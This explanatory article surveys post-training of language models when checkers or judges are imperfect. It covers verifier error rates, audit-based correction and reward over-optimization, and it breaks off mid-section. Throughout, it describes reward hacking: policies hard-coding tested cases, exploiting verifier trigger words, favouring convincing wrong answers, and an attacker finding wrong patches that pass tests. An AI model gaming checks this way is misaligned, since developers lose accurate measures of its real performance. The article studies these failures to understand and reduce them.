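# Training AI systems without ground truth or a stronger judge: why verification-based and critic-based methods fail, and what remains

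## What do these training methods need from their checker?

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to make its answers more correct, more useful or less harmful. In some post-training, people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

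Reinforcement learning needs a source of scores, and developers usually have one of two. The first is ground truth, meaning the answer or verdict that is correct regardless of what any model or judge says. The second is a judge at least as capable as the model being trained. A competition mathematics problem comes with a known answer. A long, unchecked proof does not, but a mathematician with enough time could check it. A research plan has no answer key, and if the model plans research better than its supervisors do, no stronger judge is available to score the plan. Training without ground truth or a stronger judge means improving a model on tasks like the research plan.

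### The training loop

The model being trained is called the *policy*. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model by sampling 16 answers to each question from the policy and using a program to give each answer a reward. The algorithm calculates each answer's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

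Suppose 4 of the 16 answers earn a reward of 1 and the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each rewarded answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each unrewarded one about −0.58. Now suppose one of the four was wrong and the program accepted it by mistake. It gets the same +1.73. Nothing else in the update contains any information about whether an answer is right. (If all 16 answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.)

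Authors use several words for whatever supplies the score, and not always consistently. A *verifier* is an automatic check that accepts or rejects an answer: an answer match, a unit test, a proof checker. A *judge* is a model or person whose verdict or score on an answer serves as the reward or label. A *reward model* is a judge of one particular build, usually a language model whose output layer developers have swapped for one that produces a single number, trained on examples of which answers people prefer. A *critic* comments on an answer without giving the final verdict, so its comment only matters if something acts on it, often the policy revising its own work. (Older reinforcement-learning texts use "critic" for a network that predicts future reward, which is a different thing.)

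### Where the reward comes from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) scores answers with a model trained on people's choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard method. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model $r$ learns to predict their choices, typically by assuming that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the annotator is equally likely to pick either answer. If they differ by 2, the annotator picks the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. The policy is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

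Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) drops the reward model and uses a verifier. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented post-training recipe, which gives the objective as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[v(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big],\qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

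Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, the KL term measures how far the policy's answers have drifted from that model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalized. The reward $\alpha$ was 10. About half of the roughly 30,000 training prompts were mathematics problems, for which a program extracted the final answer and compared it with the key. The rest set explicit constraints on the form of the response, and each type of constraint had a small checking function. The formula gives the reward if the answer is correct, but the code can only give it if the program accepts the answer, and much of the trouble with RLVR comes from the difference between those two conditions.

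Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is RLHF with a language model judge in place of the human annotators. In Constitutional AI, an influential early version, a model picks the better of two answers, and its choices become the labels. RLAIF is appealing because AI labels cost less than human ones. Liu and colleagues describe the AI judge's preferences as a proxy for human preferences, which leaves open how closely the two match and how the judge's biases affect the trained policy. They also note that many systems keep some human supervision as an anchor.

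All three can suffer *reward hacking*: training that raises the measured reward while real performance falls. A reward model that is accurate on average across its test data can still fail here, because the policy's answers aren't a random sample of that data. Training moves the policy towards whatever scores well, including answers that the reward model overrates, some of which may never have appeared in the preference data. Liu and colleagues give repetitive, overlong and stylistically exaggerated text as typical results. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because of this risk. For general tasks such as writing, they used one only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because they found that longer exposure could lead to hacking.

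### The two assumptions

The methods above rest on two assumptions, and a developer normally needs at least one of them to be true.

Assumption (a) is that correctness is checkable. Each training prompt needs a procedure that is practical to run on every answer the policy produces. The procedure may make mistakes, but its verdicts must follow the ground truth closely enough that when more answers are accepted, more are correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says the reward must be reliable enough that optimizing it improves the real task. The first-stage model of Guo and colleagues trained for 10,400 steps on 512 answers a step, or about 5.3 million scored answers, which is too many for a panel of experts to mark.

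Assumption (b) is that the judge or critic is at least as good as the policy at telling good from bad among the answers this policy actually writes. Authors often leave (b) unstated, but Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* that earlier methods for improving reasoning either need ground-truth verification or assume a critic as strong as the policy.

| | Judge or critic at least as capable as the policy | Judge or critic weaker than the policy |
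|---|---|---|
| **Correctness is checkable** | RLVR, with a strong judge or critic for qualities the check misses | RLVR alone, since an answer match needs no skill at the task |
| **Correctness is not checkable** | RLHF on tasks that people judge well; RLAIF with a stronger model as judge | **Neither assumption holds:** weak labels, weak critics, debate |

The bottom-right cell covers *scalable oversight*. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Bowman and colleagues defined the term in 2022 as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the relevant skills. The paper reports progress in limited settings but no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

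One popular approach fits the table badly. When a model judges its own answers, the judge is exactly as capable as the policy, being the same network, so on paper (b) holds. Yet the judge brings no knowledge that the policy lacked, and it may share every blind spot. Self-judgement belongs with the hard cases until someone shows that a model can judge answers better than it writes them. (That difference has a formal version, the generation-verification gap.)

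### Three ways to lack ground truth

"No ground truth" covers at least three situations, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes ground truth exists but is expensive to obtain. A long proof is either valid or not, and a competent mathematician can usually find out which, but someone has to pay for enough of the mathematician's hours. In such cases, a cheaper check, or a careful check of a small sample, could supply much of the missing information.

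Even when nobody knows the answer to a problem yet, a proposed answer can often be checked. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) introduces HorizonMath, a benchmark that draws on open problems from the research literature. A short program can mark every submission by comparing a proposed formula with a high-precision numerical value, testing whether a solution beats the best published one, or confirming that a constructed object has the required properties. Assumption (a) holds for these problems even though no answer key exists. It fails for an open question whose answer nobody could recognize as correct when they saw it, such as whether a proposed line of research will succeed.

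Some questions, such as those of taste or value, have no settled answer. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a reward model scores responses to questions with no definitive answer, such as creative writing, using only the question and the response. (The report treats these separately from questions that a rule can check and from free-form questions with a known answer, for which a model decides whether the response matches.) On matters of taste or value, more checking doesn't uncover a fact, because there is none. It gives a better record of what certain people prefer, so the choice of people matters. Assumption (b) also becomes hard to interpret, since it isn't obvious what it would mean for a judge to be *less capable* than a policy at liking a poem.

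### Solving and judging are different skills

A "weaker" judge might be worse at solving the task or worse at judging answers to it. Only the second violates assumption (b), and the two abilities can differ widely. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives familiar examples. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. A website may take a team of engineers years to build, but someone who could never have built it can quickly check whether it works, and so can still supply a good reward for it.

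A model can also be good at producing answers but bad at judging them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final-answer rewards, strong enough to saturate some well-known competitions, often declare incorrect proofs valid even when the flaws are obvious. When they asked their own proof-writing model to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even where a separately trained judge easily found errors. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) directly tests whether the two skills usually go together, by checking on each question whether the models that answer correctly are also the ones that judge correctly.

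Judging is harder in training than the sudoku cases may suggest. Checking a sudoku is easy for every possible grid, including one designed to fool the checker, but most judging isn't like that. A reviewer may do well on ordinary essays but do badly once a policy has spent thousands of steps finding the kinds of essay that the reviewer overrates. (b) requires the judge to be accurate on those essays too, and its accuracy before training is only weak evidence that it will be.

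### A competition problem, a proof and a research plan

The competition problem is the easy case. Answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are numbers, which a program can compare, so assumption (a) holds and (b) is irrelevant. Guo and colleagues' first-stage model rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME during training on rewards of this kind. But the program checks only the final number, so a policy that reaches the right one by bad logic or a lucky mistake earns full reward.

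A long proof may have no final number to compare, and then (a) holds only if experts spend time grading. Shao and colleagues had mathematicians score a sample of machine-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). They then trained a model to predict the scores, with a reward of $1-|s'-s|$ for a prediction $s'$ when the expert's score was $s$. They call this model a verifier, but it is a judge by the definitions above. It could get full reward by predicting the right score while citing invented flaws, so they trained a second model, on further expert ratings, to check that the flaws were real.

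The proof-writing model they trained against this judge solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, as marked by human experts. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced the human ones entirely, and quality checks found that they agreed well with expert judgement. The training still relied on ground truth, because the information about correctness came from the mathematicians' scores at the start. The result shows that a limited amount of this information can support much further training when (b) holds well enough.

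The research plan meets neither assumption, at least once the policy plans better than its supervisors. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, to fuzzy, where the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may disagree. People can judge some fuzzy tasks without trouble, such as whether a picture shows a bus, even though nobody can specify exactly what makes it a picture of a bus. The authors worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is *systematically* flawed. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium of light waves, without supporting evidence. A policy trained on their approval would have learned to write plans for studying the aether. This is an argument from history and not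 a measurement, but it explains why more reviewers might not help, since averaging their judgements doesn't remove an error they share.

Few real tasks sit cleanly in one cell of the table, and both assumptions can fail by degrees. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe a verifier by two error rates: $\rho_0$, the chance that it accepts a wrong answer, and $\rho_1$, the chance that it rejects a right one. If the policy is right with probability $p$ and acceptance pays 1, the expected reward is

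$$(1-\rho_1)\,p+\rho_0\,(1-p)=\rho_0+(1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,p.$$

With $\rho_0=0.1$ and $\rho_1=0.2$, each gain in correctness still raises the reward, but by 70% as much as it would with an error-free checker. As long as the two rates sum to less than 1 and stay the same for every answer, the noise weakens the signal without reversing it. The second condition is more likely to fail, because some wrong answers pass more easily than others and training steers the policy towards them. As a result, $\rho_0$ can rise during training. A judge slightly weaker than the policy has the same problem, though its errors fit this two-rate model less neatly. The following sections review experiments that measure how fast these errors grow and how much real improvement remains despite them.

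## What happens when an automatic checker accepts wrong answers?

Suppose a policy answers a question correctly with probability $p$. The verifier accepts every correct answer, but it also accepts a share $f$ of the wrong ones (the error rate called $\rho_0$ above). Each wrong answer that gets through is an *accepted error*. The fraction of accepted answers that are correct is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

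If a checker accepts 5% of wrong answers ($f=0.05$) and the policy is right half the time ($p=0.5$), about 95% of the accepted answers are correct. At $p=0.1$ the figure is 69%, and at $p=0.01$ it is 17%. At $p=0.01$, 1,000 answers contain 10 right ones and 990 wrong ones, and the checker accepts about 50 of the wrong ones, so training rewards roughly five mistakes for every correct answer.

Odds make the reason easier to see. Before the check, the odds that an answer is right are $p$ to $1-p$. Acceptance multiplies those odds by $1/f$, here 20, regardless of the task. A factor of 20 is plenty when the odds start at 1 to 1 and far too little when they start at 1 to 99. For 95% of accepted answers to be correct at $p=0.01$, the verifier could let through only about one wrong answer in 1,900. (Wrong rejections barely matter to this calculation. A verifier that also rejects a fifth of the correct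 answers multiplies the odds by 16 instead of 20.)

A checker that works well on tasks the policy can already do may be nearly useless on tasks it can't do, which are often the ones the training was for.

### Sampling until something passes

Sampling answers until the verifier accepts one does not fix this. Each attempt is a fresh draw, so the first accepted answer is correct with the probability given by the formula, however many attempts it took. More attempts only raise the chance that the verifier accepts something.

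When questions vary in difficulty, extra attempts make the accepted answers worse on average. For example, half the questions might be easy ($p=0.5$) and half hard ($p=0.01$), with $f=0.05$ for both. With one attempt per question, about 13% of accepted answers are wrong, because few answers to the hard questions pass. With unlimited attempts, every question eventually gets an accepted answer, and 44% of those answers are wrong.

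Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on two collections of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original unit tests as the verifier and extended versions with many more tests as a stand-in for ground truth. The weaker a model was, the more often its accepted programs failed the extended tests, so $f$ depends on the model as well as the checker. For some weaker models, a program that passed the original tests was still less likely to be correct than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could close the gap.

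They then scored a correct program as 1, finding no passing program as 0, and an accepted error as a set penalty. When the penalty was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even with no penalty for compute. When the penalty was high enough, it was best to make no attempts. This happened because, as in the mixture above, most problems were either easy or hard for a given model, so the easy ones passed within a few attempts and later attempts went to problems where an accepted error was more likely.

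A minority of problems with poor tests accounted for much of the effect. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain why the rate of accepted errors climbed steeply with extra attempts for one Llama model but only gradually for the Code Llama models. The models are old and the problems easy by current standards, so the exact numbers won't carry over, but the ceiling applies to any verifier with $f>0$.

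Developers also use resampling to build training sets. They sample many answers, keep those that pass and train on them. The formula then gives the share of the training set that is correctly labelled. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that this limits how much weak models can gain from such data, though they didn't train any models to test it.

### Three populations of answers

In reinforcement learning, the policy changes in response to the verifier, so the share of its accepted answers that are wrong changes too. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when that share grows. They sort all possible answers into three populations: correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. The verifier stays fixed and accepts all correct answers, so training only changes how often the policy produces answers from each population.

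Let $p_G$ be the probability of a correct answer and $p_H$ the probability of a wrong answer that the checker accepts. The acceptance rate is $a=p_G+p_H$, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong is $q=p_H/a$. The developer wants a high $p_G=a(1-q)$, but the average reward is $a$ and does not depend on $q$.

Moya and colleagues model training as gradient flow, in which the parameters move continuously in whatever direction raises $a$ fastest. Acceptance can then never fall. With a dot for the rate of change during training,

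$$\dot p_G=(1-q)\,\dot a-a\,\dot q .$$

The first term is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more answers, and the second is the correctness lost because a larger share of the accepted answers is wrong. Reward rises while correctness falls exactly when the loss is larger, that is, when $a\dot q>(1-q)\dot a$. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of answers and 30% of those are wrong, so that 42% of all answers are correct. If it later accepts 80% and half of those are wrong, the developer sees the reward rise by 20 points, although the share of correct answers has fallen to 40%.

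A growing share of accepted errors is therefore not yet reward hacking, since correctness can still improve if acceptance rises fast enough. But it's the thing to watch, and two terms determine whether it grows. For each population, let $s$ be the direction in parameter space that most quickly makes answers of that kind more likely (formally, the gradient of the log of the population's probability). With $N$ for rejected answers,

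$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G}=a(1-a)\Big[\underbrace{(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)}_{\text{correctness-to-hack leakage}}+\underbrace{q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}}\Big].$$

*Hack bias* comes from the wrong answers that the policy already produces and the checker accepts. These answers earn full reward, so they contribute to each update in proportion to their share, $q$, and push the policy towards producing more of them. This term is never negative, and it is self-reinforcing because a larger $q$ makes the push stronger, other things equal.

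*Correctness-to-hack leakage* depends on how learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones affects the policy's tendency to hack. Suppose a coding policy learns to write programs whose output matches the tests. If this raises the probability of programs that merely hard-code the tested cases even more than that of genuine solutions, leakage is positive. If learning the task properly makes hard-coding less likely, leakage is negative and may outweigh hack bias.

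The simplest case has one question, one answer of each kind, and an independent parameter for each answer. The rate of change is then $(1-a)(p_H-p_G)$. Whichever of the two accepted answers starts out more probable becomes more probable relative to the other, whether or not it is correct.

Moya and colleagues checked the theory on a small artificial policy whose gradients they could calculate exactly. It started with two thirds of its answers accepted, a leakage of −1 and a hack bias of $4q$. With $q=0.1$, leakage and hack bias sum to −0.6, and reward and correctness rose together. With $q=0.3$, the sum is +0.2, and correctness rose at first, then declined while reward kept climbing. With $q=0.5$, correctness fell throughout. They then held $q$ at 0.3 and changed only the features of the rejected answers. Correctness no longer declined when this change brought leakage to −3, and it declined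 early when the change brought leakage to +1. Even in this toy model, then, the initial rate of accepted errors isn't enough to predict how training will go.

### Why the training record is not enough

A developer who suspects that the checker has accepted wrong answers can search every prompt, sampled answer and verdict, the parameters and gradients at each step, and anything a program can calculate from these. Moya and colleagues prove three limits on what the developer can learn from this record. A single question with two accepted answers, A and B, illustrates the technique that all three proofs use.

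A and B could both be correct, or only A, or only B. If the same training were run in each of these three cases, from the same initial model and with the same random seed, the first prompt and the policy's sampled answer would be the same. The verifier would return the same verdict, because it accepts both A and B in all three cases, so the update would also be the same. Each later step would then start from identical models and repeat this pattern, so the three training records would match exactly however long training ran.

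The first limit is on *detection*. An alarm that uses only the record receives the same input whether both answers are correct or only A is. It goes off in both cases or in neither, so it either raises a false alarm or misses the errors. Adding randomness doesn't help, because the alarm's chance of catching real errors still equals its chance of a false alarm.

If the developer learns from another source that one of the two answers is wrong, only the second and third worlds remain, and the problem is to identify which answer is wrong. Any guess about A is right in one of these worlds and wrong in the other. The method's error probabilities in the two worlds therefore sum to 1, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

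Training that can't identify which accepted answers are wrong also can't guarantee what Moya and colleagues call *selective control*, which means making accepted errors rarer without making correct answers rarer. If only A is correct, the adjustment to training has to lower the probability of B without lowering that of A, and if only B is correct, it has to do the reverse. The records are identical in both cases, so the adjustment is the same and can't meet both requirements.

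This last result also covers regularization, including the KL penalty in Tulu 3's objective. The penalty does limit how much the probability of accepted errors can change. If the divergence between the trained and starting models is $K$, the change is at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. But the penalty depends only on those two models, so it limits increases in the probability of correct answers in the same way, and it will restore the starting mix of correct answers and accepted errors even where training had improved it.

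The proofs make three assumptions. One is that the verifier never changes. If someone adds tests partway through, the new verdicts may carry new information. Another is that the verifier rejects no correct answers. The conclusion holds even without this assumption, because the larger set of possible worlds still contains the ones used in the proofs.

The assumption that carries the weight is that nobody knows anything about the task beyond the verdicts. Every way of dividing the accepted answers into right and wrong counts as possible, including absurd ones. A developer who opens an accepted program and finds that it returns a stored value for each tested input knows that it isn't a general solution. This knowledge eliminates the worlds in which the program is correct, and if those were the worlds the proof needed, the proof no longer applies. Moya and colleagues are explicit that they rule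 out a guarantee across all possible truths, and that a particular monitor may well succeed on a particular task. A language model that reads the policy's code has a great deal of outside knowledge from pretraining. So the theorems are a reason not to expect much from more elaborate logging of the same verdicts. They are not a reason to give up on reading the answers. (Eliminating the awkward worlds doesn't supply a working method either. It only removes this particular obstacle to one.)

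### Correcting the policy with audits

Moya and colleagues propose obtaining the missing information through *audits*, which reveal whether an accepted answer is correct. One can then use a set of audits to estimate $h$, the direction in parameter space that most quickly raises the probability of accepted errors, and adjust each update to push against it.

Simply subtracting $h$ has a side effect. Correct answers and accepted errors share the same network, so a push against the errors may suppress correct answers as well. The proposed method, *projected audit correction*, first removes from $h$ whatever part of it points along the reward gradient $g$:

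$$u=-\lambda\,h_\perp,\qquad h_\perp=h-\frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. For a small enough step, this correction leaves the growth of acceptance exactly as it was. Since acceptance is the sum of correct answers and accepted errors, whatever probability the correction takes from the errors must go to correct answers. Accepted errors become rarer in absolute terms when $\lambda\lVert h_\perp\rVert^2>h\cdot g$, meaning that the correction outweighs the pressure from the verifier's reward.

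If the correction stays strong throughout training, there is also a bound on the share of accepted errors at time $t$:

$$q(t)\le e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\,q(0)+\frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}\big(1-e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\big).$$

Here $D$ is the reward's maximum pressure towards errors, and $\kappa$ measures how strongly the correction reduces them. The initial errors decay, but the bound allows some errors to remain for as long as the pressure continues. The theorem unrealistically assumes that audits cover every accepted error the policy produces. One can instead audit each accepted answer with a known probability and divide each discovered error's contribution by that probability. This makes the estimate of $h$ correct on average, but noisy when audits are rare.

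A test of this on a language model used Qwen2-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, and a deliberately bad verifier. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule table, giving a 12-digit answer, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which the last two digits were correct and the rest were not, so a copied hint always passed the verifier but was always wrong. After supervised training on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers, the model had 20 rounds of reinforcement learning on 320 sampled answers in total. The figures are averages over five runs, measured on separate test prompts.

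| | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Verifier reward only | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, every accepted answer audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Unprojected correction, every accepted answer audited | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Unprojected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

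In the second row, the model went from passing the verifier about 70% of the time to almost always, but it nearly stopped giving correct answers. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers (about 72 labels per run) kept most of the benefit of auditing all of them (293 labels).

The plain version finished at least as well as the version with projection, but projection raised correctness faster. After five rounds, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with projection and 65.6% without it.

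This demonstration used a task designed to go wrong. The wrong answer was printed in the prompt, accepted errors outnumbered correct answers from the start, and the audits were never mistaken. The experiment also lacked a comparison with the most obvious use of the same labels, which is to set the reward of every audited error to zero. In a small neural simulation where only a fixed set of answers could be audited, the probability of accepted errors stayed high if that set contained only a small fraction of them. These experiments don't establish how many audits a realistic task would need.

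### Why random errors do less damage

Many experiments seem to show the opposite, that RLVR works well even when the verifier is often wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one of them, Lv and colleagues rewarded wrong answers instead of right ones on 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% when trained with clean rewards.

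The factor $1-\rho_0-\rho_1$ in the two-rate model of Cai and colleagues, usually written $J$, is the verifier's rate of accepting correct answers minus its rate of accepting wrong ones. In *Rate or fate?*, as Gupta and Joshi summarise it, Rad and colleagues predict that the policy learns at a speed proportional to $J$ when $J$ is positive, drifts when it is zero and collapses when it is negative. Reversing 40% of rewards gives $J=0.6-0.4=0.2$, which is still positive. Reversing half gives zero, which fits Lv and colleagues' finding of no learning at that level.

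This seems to conflict with the first calculation in this section. At $p=0.01$ and $f=0.05$, five in six accepted answers are wrong, yet $J$ is 0.95, so learning should proceed at nearly full speed.

The answer depends on *which* wrong answers get through. Suppose the errors are random, so that any given wrong answer passes one time in twenty. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 1 and every particular wrong answer earns 0.05. The rewarded mistakes have nothing in common, so over many updates their effects largely cancel, while those of the correct answers add up. Now suppose that 5% of wrong answers pass *every* time, because they share a trick that the verifier misses. The rate $f$ is the same, but the trick earns exactly as much as the truth, and the policy already uses it about five times as often as it gets the answer right. Training will reinforce the trick. (For someone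 who samples until acceptance and keeps a single answer, the distinction makes no difference. There is no averaging, and the formula applies in full.)

The verifier in Moya and colleagues' model always returns the same verdict on the same answer, so all of its errors are repeatable. That's why their results don't conflict with the noise-tolerance results. Lv and colleagues' reversed questions are a middle case. The verifier was consistently wrong on each of them, but nothing distinguished them from the other questions, so the policy couldn't learn a habit from them.

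Egashira and colleagues, as reported by Gupta and Joshi, distinguish two kinds of verifier error. An error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and *systematic* if it also depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. On arithmetic tasks, a model trained with an error-free verifier was right on the first attempt 85.6% of the time. When the verifier accepted wrong answers containing the trigger word "python", the figure fell to 0.6%. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage tracked how often the model initially used the trigger, multiplied by how much advantage the trigger gave.

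Occasional use of a perfect checker had limited benefit. Using it every tenth step delayed training that would otherwise have stalled. Preventing a collapse required using it every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

Repeatable errors aren't always exploited, though. Zhang trained a policy on MBPP with its original, leaky unit tests. The leaks inflated the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on held-out problems almost unchanged, and accepted errors did not become more common over 800 steps. Presumably the wrong programs that passed shared no feature that was easy to learn. This is good evidence that not every gap in a test suite leads to disaster, but it comes from one dataset of simple problems and doesn't cover a policy that finds a general way to fool a test harness.

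There are also limits to how much random noise training can tolerate. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 30% of questions, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that noise level ($J=0.4$). El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes with a KL penalty and found that random reversals lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. Wrong acceptances also seem to do more harm than wrong rejections at the same $J$. At $J=0.3$, the policies trained by Rad and colleagues scored 16.0 on code generation when most errors were rejections and 14.6 when most were acceptances, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

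Another problem is that 44 of the 46 studies in the review that train a policy use a Qwen model, and some Qwen models improve under almost any reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from rewards assigned at random, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the same model could complete the text of more than half of them, so it had probably seen them in pretraining. A model that can improve with little information from its reward will look very tolerant of a bad reward. It is unclear how much of the tolerance in other experiments comes from this, and researchers still disagree about what causes the random-reward gains.

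### How often real checkers err

Checkers in use both accept wrong answers and reject correct ones, and which mistake is more common depends on what they test. Programs that compare a final answer with a key mostly make the second mistake. One such program rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones, according to Gupta and Joshi's review. Across several mathematics sets, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected 7–14% of correct answers, and on general science questions they rejected 42–65%. Many of these errors are trivial, such as treating "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same set of mathematically equivalent rewrites.

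Rejecting correct answers hurts training. In one comparison, fixing these wrong rejections raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%. Policies have also learned odd habits from them, such as answering in Chinese to get past a checker that rejected English. But if a checker's only errors are wrong rejections, a policy can't earn reward by giving it wrong answers.

Unit tests can accept wrong answers because they only catch the failures someone thought to test for. In the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, a model has to fix real issues in open-source software, and the project's tests determine whether the fix counts as correct. Rajan used an automated attacker to search for patches that were known to be wrong but still passed. It found one for 18.4% of the sampled tasks in a single attempt, and for 28.5% with repeated attempts.

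Those percentages give the share of *tasks* on which a deliberate search finds a wrong answer that the checker accepts, whereas $f$ is the share of a policy's ordinary wrong answers that pass. When a benchmark scores a model once and the model isn't exploiting the tests, $f$ is the number that matters. The percentages may be a better guide for training, which is itself a long search for whatever the tests accept.

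Tightening the tests is the natural response to wrong acceptances, but it can make the checker reject correct answers. When Rajan had a language model write additional tests to close the gaps, 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the project's own correct patch. A more careful procedure ran candidate repairs before accepting them, and fixed 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for a total of $3.60.

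Formal proof checkers come closest to $f=0$, but they check only whether a proof establishes a given formal statement, not whether that statement expresses the intended problem. An audit of five benchmarks for Lean, a widely used proof checker, found some statements that were vacuous and others that were impossible to prove.

Nearly all of these rates come from fixed collections of answers, not from the changing output of a policy in training. Gupta and Joshi suspect that the rates therefore understate how often such a policy produces errors it can exploit, but no one has measured this directly.

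## What happens when the judge is weaker than the model it scores?

An automatic checker gives the same reward to every answer it accepts, so a wrong answer can at best tie with a correct one. A judge usually gives a score, so a wrong answer can earn more than a correct one. Training will then favour the wrong answer, even if the judge did well on the answers developers tested it on.

### How a 90% accurate judge comes to reward errors

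Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 10 and counts 5 or more as a pass. Before training, half of the policy's answers are correct, and the judge gives them 7. Another 40% are plainly wrong and get 3. The last 10% are wrong but convincing (perhaps they apply a real theorem where it doesn't hold), and the judge gives them 9. The judge's pass/fail verdicts are therefore right on 90% of answers.

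Now train the policy on Tulu 3's objective, with the judge's score $r$ in place of the verifier's reward. The best possible policy under that objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

It multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. A smaller $\beta$ gives the score more weight.

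| $1/\beta$ | Correct | Convincing but wrong | Plainly wrong | Judge's accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 50.0% | 10.0% | 40.0% | 90.0% | 5.6 |
| 0.25 | 61.6% | 20.3% | 18.1% | 79.7% | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 60.5% | 32.9% | 6.6% | 67.1% | 7.4 |
| 1 | 40.1% | 59.3% | 0.6% | 40.7% | 8.2 |
| 2 | 8.4% | 91.6% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 8.8 |

The judge is the same in every row and always gives a particular answer the same score. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 8% because the policy stops writing the kinds of answers that the judge scores accurately. Correctness first improves, because the judge steers the policy away from obvious mistakes, and then collapses. The developer sees only the average score, which rises throughout.

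A better test result would not have helped much. If convincing errors had made up 0.1% of the answers at the start, the judge would have looked 99.9% accurate, and the errors would still have overtaken the correct answers, at $1/\beta\approx3.1$ instead of 0.8. In practice, training can reinforce a convincing error only after the policy has produced it, so the rarest ones may never appear in a short run.

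### The over-optimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall, now called *reward over-optimization*, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed to measure true quality at every stage of training, so they used one "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained other reward models, the proxies, on its labels, then optimized policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

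For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward followed a simple curve:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

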